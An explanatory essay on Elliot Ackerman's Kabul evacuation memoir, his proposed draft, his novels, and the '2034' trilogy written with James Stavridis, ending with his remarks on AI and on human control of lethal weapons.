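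A later convoy of four buses could not get in at the North Gate, so Ackerman called John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan. Allen put him in touch with the headquarters of Central Command, which was in charge of US forces in the region. The buses went round to the South Gate but were not let in there either, and after just over an hour they drove back to the Serena hotel. The reviews that describe the convoy end their accounts there, though some of the passengers may have escaped later, since Ackerman's group did get more people out. Tufts Now reports that most of the efforts described in the book succeeded.

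Others got through in smaller numbers. One couple made it past the North Gate just after Ackerman's family reached their gate at an Italian airport. Even Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was looking for contacts who could help an Afghan colleague, and Ackerman worked to get the colleague and his family out.

Molin (2023) observes in *Peter Molin's Strike Through the Mask* that Ackerman "has always been quick into print", and Penguin Press published this memoir within about a year of the events. It has five acts, like a classical tragedy, and combines three stories: the politics of the war, five evacuation cases, and the fight at Shewan. Kabul and Shewan raise the same moral problem, because both times Ackerman could not keep the Marines' rule of leaving nobody behind.

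In a very favorable review, the Washington Independent Review of Books called the book essential. The reviewer also names a man who died under Ackerman's command, Sergeant First Class Dave Nunez, whose rank is used in the Army. If Nunez was the man lost at Shewan, then the man lost there was not a Marine, and the story of a Special Forces soldier's death in an ambush may be about the same fight.

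### Volunteers, borrowed money and the draft

Ackerman argues that the wars lasted so long because most Americans didn't have to fight in them or pay higher taxes for them. Earlier governments raised taxes or drafted soldiers, and the voters affected lost patience within a few years. After 2001 the United States fought a long war with volunteers and borrowed money, a combination he thinks it had never tried before. He puts the cost of the post-9/11 wars at about $6 trillion.

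He had already set this out in TIME, and parts of the memoir's opening repeat the article almost word for word. There Ackerman (2019), in *Why Bringing Back the Draft Could Stop America's Forever Wars*, proposed what he called a "reverse-engineered draft":

- Only young people from families in the top income tax bracket would be eligible, women as well as men, and nobody could get out of it.
- They would serve for two years, and only in combat roles such as infantry, tanks and artillery.
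- The number of draftees would be about 65,000, or 5 percent of the active-duty force.

If 65,000 people are drafted each year, as his wording suggests, and each serves two years, about 130,000 draftees would be in uniform at once, or 10 percent of the force.

The idea came from a friend in August 2012, while he and Ackerman were escorting the body of Gunnery Sergeant Jonathan Gifford to Arlington National Cemetery. Angry at the lunchtime crowds across the river, the friend said he was for a draft. Ackerman objected that the people in those crowds would be terrible at fighting, but the friend doubted that the military needed to be so good at it.

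Ackerman thinks the threat of a draft would matter more than the number of draftees. He has in mind families whose calls senators return, and he expects them to use that influence against unnecessary wars. He chose them partly because earlier drafts had spared such families. Nineteen Harvard College alumni died in Vietnam, compared with 64 from one much smaller high school in a poor part of Philadelphia.

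Vietnam is also the best evidence against his case for a draft. The draft helped turn the public against that war, but it supplied soldiers for years before the war ended. *How To Stop A New 'Forever War'* (The National Interest, 2020) doubts that conscription would restrain policymakers at all and argues that it would weaken the military. The parents Ackerman wants to worry are also the people best placed to stop Congress from passing the law. He may not expect it to pass. *Marine veteran* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021) quotes him telling an audience, "I'm not serious but I'm kind of serious." He argued for a draft again in January 2024, in an article for the Jewish Policy Center.

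Dov Zakheim, who reviewed *The Fifth Act* for NDU Press (2023), was the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, from 2001 to 2004. He accepts that the combination of a long war, borrowed money and a volunteer force was new. Vietnam was long and ran on borrowed money, but draftees fought in it, and the volunteers of the 1991 Gulf War finished quickly. He adds that nobody knew beforehand how short the Gulf War would be. That counts against any suggestion that leaders choose a long war when they choose how to pay for it, but not against Ackerman's claim that cheap wars are easier to continue.

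Zakheim also agrees that Iraq drew attention away from Afghanistan, and recalls having to fund preparations for war in Iraq while operations in Afghanistan continued. But he puts more of the blame on Vice President Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, than on President Bush. He shares Ackerman's anger at the Trump administration's deal with the Taliban and at President Biden's failure to plan an evacuation, and he calls the volunteers' efforts heroic.

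Zakheim objects to the book's many flashbacks and to what he calls its rants. He thinks Ackerman goes easy on President Obama, who could have struck Syria over its chemical weapons without waiting for Congress or the voters. He also thinks bitterness has blinded Ackerman to the generosity of ordinary Americans, and cites the nearly $50 billion in aid that the United States directed to Ukraine in 2022. I don't find this example convincing. The aid put no American troops into combat and came with no war tax, so Ackerman could cite it to support his own argument. Zakheim is also wrong that the memoir came out before Russia invaded Ukraine, since it was published in the summer of 2022, about six months after the invasion.

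### The other novels

Ackerman has published four more novels, apart from those he writes with James Stavridis. In *Waiting for Eden* (2018), a dead Marine tells the story of a badly burned friend in hospital and the friend's wife. *Red Dress in Black and White* (2020) is about an American woman in Istanbul who tries to leave her Turkish husband. *Halcyon* (2023) is set in an America where Al Gore won the 2000 election and scientists have learned to bring back the dead.

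*Sheepdogs* (2025) is a comedy about a former CIA officer and a former Afghan pilot who are short of money after the fall of Kabul and steal a private jet. The pilot goes by "the Big Cheese Aziz", which combines the names of the narrator of *Green on Blue* and one of the two soldiers in that book's dedication. Ackerman told The Fletcher School that he and his old comrades mostly tell each other funny stories, and that he had been leaving these out of his books. Apple Studios and Tom Hanks are planning a series based on *Sheepdogs*.

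## How did the collaboration with James Stavridis begin?

Ackerman wrote three further novels with James Stavridis, a retired four-star admiral who spent 37 years in the US Navy and ended his career there as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. Stavridis was then dean until 2018 of the Fletcher School, where Ackerman had earned his master's degree.

Stavridis told Seck (2021, *In '2034,' an Admiral and a Marine Combat Veteran Imagine the Next World War*) that he met Ackerman at a Fletcher alumni event in 2013, when Stavridis had just left the Navy. Ackerman usually begins the story with the semester he spent at Fletcher as writer-in-residence, at Stavridis's invitation. In a 2024 Intercontinental Exchange podcast, Ackerman recalled that he asked what his duties would be and Stavridis, then the dean, sent him a bulleted list. One item was to talk with the dean about books when the dean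 felt like it. Ackerman said Stavridis was so well read that he struggled to keep up with him in these talks.

These accounts are compatible. Ackerman and Stavridis most likely met in 2013 and became close during the residency, which Jewish Insider's *'Imagining is a deterrent'* also treats as the start of the friendship. They cannot have met while Stavridis was dean and Ackerman was studying there, as the Los Angeles Times' *How an admiral and a war vet-turned-novelist teamed up* (2021) reports, because Ackerman graduated in 2003, a decade before Stavridis arrived.

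### The pitch and the trial chapter

Stavridis had published nine works of nonfiction, but he wanted to write a novel. His models were Cold War books that frightened readers with the prospect of war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Tufts Now's *Could This Cause World War III?* names one of them, *The Third World War* by the British general Sir John Hackett. Another was *The Bedford Incident*, a 1963 novel by Mark Rascovich in which an American destroyer hunts a Soviet submarine through the North Atlantic and the captain's personality helps bring on disaster. Stavridis loved the book but found its single ship almost claustrophobic. He wanted to write about the same danger on a larger scale, with China as the adversary.

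Stavridis also remembered a scare in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane over the South China Sea and China held the plane's crew of 24 until diplomats settled the matter. He told the journalist Peter Bergen, in Audible's *"In the Room with Peter Bergen" transcript*, that it could easily have ended differently.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Stavridis took the idea to Scott Moyers, his editor at Penguin Press, in the fall of 2018. Moyers told him that he was a great guy but not a novelist, and that he knew someone who was. Stavridis told Seck that he kept pestering Moyers, who kept "politely bunting me off", so Moyers may have turned him down more than once.

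The novelist was Ackerman, whom Moyers also edited. Ackerman has given two accounts of whether Moyers knew that he and Stavridis were already friends. In 2021 he told Seck that Moyers knew this when suggesting the partnership. In the 2024 podcast, he said that Moyers took him to lunch and asked whether he had heard of a retired admiral called Stavridis, unaware that they knew each other. The 2024 version makes a better story but was told longer after the events. Coffee or Die Magazine wrongly says that Moyers represents Ackerman, which is an agent's job.

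Ackerman hesitated because he had never written with anyone, and tales of seafaring and brinkmanship were not his kind of story. He had also left the Marines as a "lowly captain", he told Bergen, and did not like the idea of arguing about adverbs with a former Supreme Allied Commander. So they agreed to try one chapter.

Ackerman and Stavridis wrote the "Wén Rui Incident" chapter, in which American warships come across a Chinese fishing vessel in the South China Sea and the encounter turns into a battle. Ackerman compared it to the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident, which drew the United States deeper into Vietnam. The chapter went well, and they had a contract by the time they had three chapters. They finished the book in about a year and a half. *Wired* devoted a whole print issue to the first four chapters, and Penguin Press published *2034* on 9 March 2021.

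### Who does what

Ackerman and Stavridis begin each chapter by talking at length about what will happen in it. Stavridis outlines the chapter and Ackerman writes the first draft, leaving notes where he wants Stavridis to fill something in. They then send the draft back and forth until it reads as the work of one person before starting the next chapter. Ackerman has also described the outlining as joint work, so the division of work is less strict than this suggests.

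For their second novel, for example, Ackerman drafted a scene in which a character of doubtful loyalties reads a trashy pulp novel. In revising it, Stavridis suggested that the character also read Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. The interviewer in Tufts Now's *It's 2054, and Civil War Seems Near* had taken the Tocqueville as a sign that the man was not a villain.

Ackerman and Stavridis both wanted a short book about a few people, not a technical thriller with a huge cast. *2034* has five main characters, two of whom draw most clearly on each author's military service. Sarah Hunt is the American officer whose ships the Chinese sink at the start. Stavridis gave her his former command, Destroyer Squadron 21, and she goes on to lead carrier strike groups, as he had.

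Qassem Farshad is a brigadier general in the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with foreign militias. Ackerman drew on what he knew of the paramilitaries he had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, but he also told Tufts Now that he could identify with Farshad. Their careers are similar. Farshad has spent decades in the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria, all of which Ackerman fought in or reported on, and the Quds Force does for Iran much of what Ackerman did for the CIA at Shkin. Ackerman's essay about Abu Hassar also describes an enemy whose career ran parallel to his own.

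Other characters are harder to divide between the two men. Both see themselves in Sandy Chowdhury, a White House national security official, because both had held similar government jobs. Ackerman also learned from Stavridis. In their question-and-answer page for the book, Ackerman admits that he had not been prepared for the many ways in which the United States was vulnerable to cyberattacks.

### "Imagination is a national security imperative"

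In the novel, cyberattacks knock out American military communications while Iran captures a US pilot. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a world war, but each responds to the other's last move by escalating slightly. The United States is the first to use a tactical nuclear weapon, China retaliates, and India gains the most in the end. Ackerman says the novel's only villain is war itself.

He justifies writing such a book by arguing that "imagination is a national security imperative." He told Jewish Insider that the three great national security disasters to hit the United States in the past century or so were Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and the coronavirus pandemic. He called them "failures of imagination" and said officials might have prevented or softened them by thinking harder about the threats beforehand. He compares the present to the summer of 1914, when Europeans thought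 their royal families were too closely related to fight. He says Americans now put the same trust in their trade with China.

He gave Bergen the Cold War as an example of imagination helping to prevent a war. The Americans and Soviets agreed on almost nothing, he said, but both had imagined a nuclear war thoroughly enough to know they did not want one. He described the novels as "prophylactic work" of the same kind.

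September 11 fits best of his three disasters. The commission that investigated the attacks found a failure of imagination, although it also listed failures of policy, capabilities and management. The pandemic fits badly, because people had imagined such a disaster two years earlier and the country was still not ready. In 2018, as Jewish Insider mentions, Johns Hopkins University ran an exercise in which government officials had to respond to a highly contagious virus that spread by coughing.

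Pearl Harbor is a mixed case. On the Intercontinental Exchange podcast, Ackerman praised the Marine Corps for developing amphibious operations in the 1920s and 1930s, before it needed them for the island campaigns of the Pacific war. American officers had therefore foreseen a good deal of that war, which helped them fight it but did not stop Japan from starting it. In the Cold War, each side had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter the other, and nobody can say how much the novels and films added.

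The argument is stronger as a claim about what fiction can teach. Stavridis worries most about escalation, in which each side hits back a little harder than it was hit. A briefing paper can describe that pattern in a paragraph, but a novel can show how each step looks reasonable to an officer and how the steps add up. It can also make readers doubt their assumptions, such as that American ships and aircraft could fight with their networks down. Far more people will read it, too. In 2024 Stavridis estimated that *2034* had 300,000 or 400,000 readers, compared with perhaps a thousand for a good policy book.

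A novel cannot show how likely a war is. Its writers decide what everybody does, including the Chinese, so no real opponent can surprise them. Convincing detail makes a story feel more probable, even though each added event makes the whole sequence less likely. Bergen brought up H. G. Wells, who foresaw tanks, air warfare and the atomic bomb. Stavridis replied that Wells had also predicted an alien invasion. Readers at the time could not tell from the books which of these to prepare for.

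Ackerman usually answers that he and Stavridis are speculating, not predicting. That is fair, but it makes *2034* little help to anyone deciding which of several possible disasters to spend money preparing for. When Publishers Weekly asked Stavridis in 2024 about a one-term Mike Pence presidency that *2034* mentions in passing, he said that the broad themes of such a book have to hold up, but readers will forgive the details. Yet the broad theme, rivalry between the United States and China, was the part that officials in 2021 needed the least help imagining. Stavridis also still holds a security clearance and avoids classified material, so the book may leave out some of what he knows best.

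### *2054* and *2084*

Ackerman and Stavridis both say they planned a trilogy from the beginning. Stavridis had picked out three problems for the century: relations with China, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, and the climate. By his account, the idea of civil conflict in the United States came later.

Ackerman had already thought about this subject. In 2021 he told Seck that the divisions at home were "not that many degrees removed" from the sectarian ones he had seen in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. He and Stavridis were already writing the second novel when rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January of that year. In Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Ackerman says he thinks they were in the middle of writing the part where order breaks down in Washington.

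Penguin Press published *2054* in March 2024. It opens with the death of President Ángel Castro, who is in his third term and wants a fourth. He collapses during a speech, apparently from a heart attack, but someone may have killed him by altering his genes from a distance. His supporters and opponents disagree about what happened, and the country comes close to civil war. Meanwhile, several governments are racing to reach the singularity, which in the novel is the point where human and machine learning merge into a single consciousness. Ackerman and Stavridis took the idea from *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also appears as a character.

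The last novel, *2084*, came out on 12 May 2026. Storms have become so frequent that the authorities number them instead of naming them, and much of the land near the equator is barely habitable. A group of equatorial countries, the Reparationists, demands land from the richer countries it blames. The United States and China, now allies, lead the other side, called the Consortium. Publishers Weekly's favorable review, *2084* (2026), says the two countries formed it against an alliance of India and Japan, but Ackerman counted India as a member of the Consortium in NPR's *In '2084,' authors fictionalize global threats as a real world warning* (2026). He also said that alliances shift during the book, which may explain the difference.

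In an NPR interview, Mary Louise Kelly reminded Ackerman of his hope that imagining the worst might help people avoid it, and said this felt tough with climate change, where the worst already seemed to be arriving. He answered only that the books were meant to speculate about what could happen "if we're not awake and aware". Her objection is a good one. Governments have had detailed pictures of a hotter world for decades, so a lack of imagination is hardly what has held them back.

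### Ackerman's own remarks on AI

In March 2024 Ackerman compared AI to industry in the nineteenth century and nuclear weapons in the twentieth, over which great powers had also competed. He said in KALW's *In new novel '2054', technology is advancing, but is humanity able to catch up?* (2024) that people could learn from how earlier generations had adapted. Stavridis said in the same interview that a country has to match its opponent's technology. Later that month Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that the race was zero-sum, because the first nation to join human and machine consciousness would gain a vast advantage. He also asked how a democracy could survive without basic agreement about what is true. He said that he and Stavridis do not use ChatGPT to write.

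His later remarks are more about weapons. In May 2024 he told Fox News that AI would change everything from targeting to command, and asked, "Who gets to decide to pull the trigger?" In a debate at the Council on Foreign Relations on 15 September 2025, Ackerman and Laura Walker McDonald of the International Committee of the Red Cross argued for keeping lethal decisions in human hands. Their opponents, Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military technology, and Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued for letting AI carry out a mission once a human has activated it. The dispute was therefore over how long human control should last. Open to Debate released the debate in October as *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025) and rebroadcast it on 9 April 2026, after several weeks of war with Iran in which both sides had made heavy use of drones and AI-driven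 targeting.
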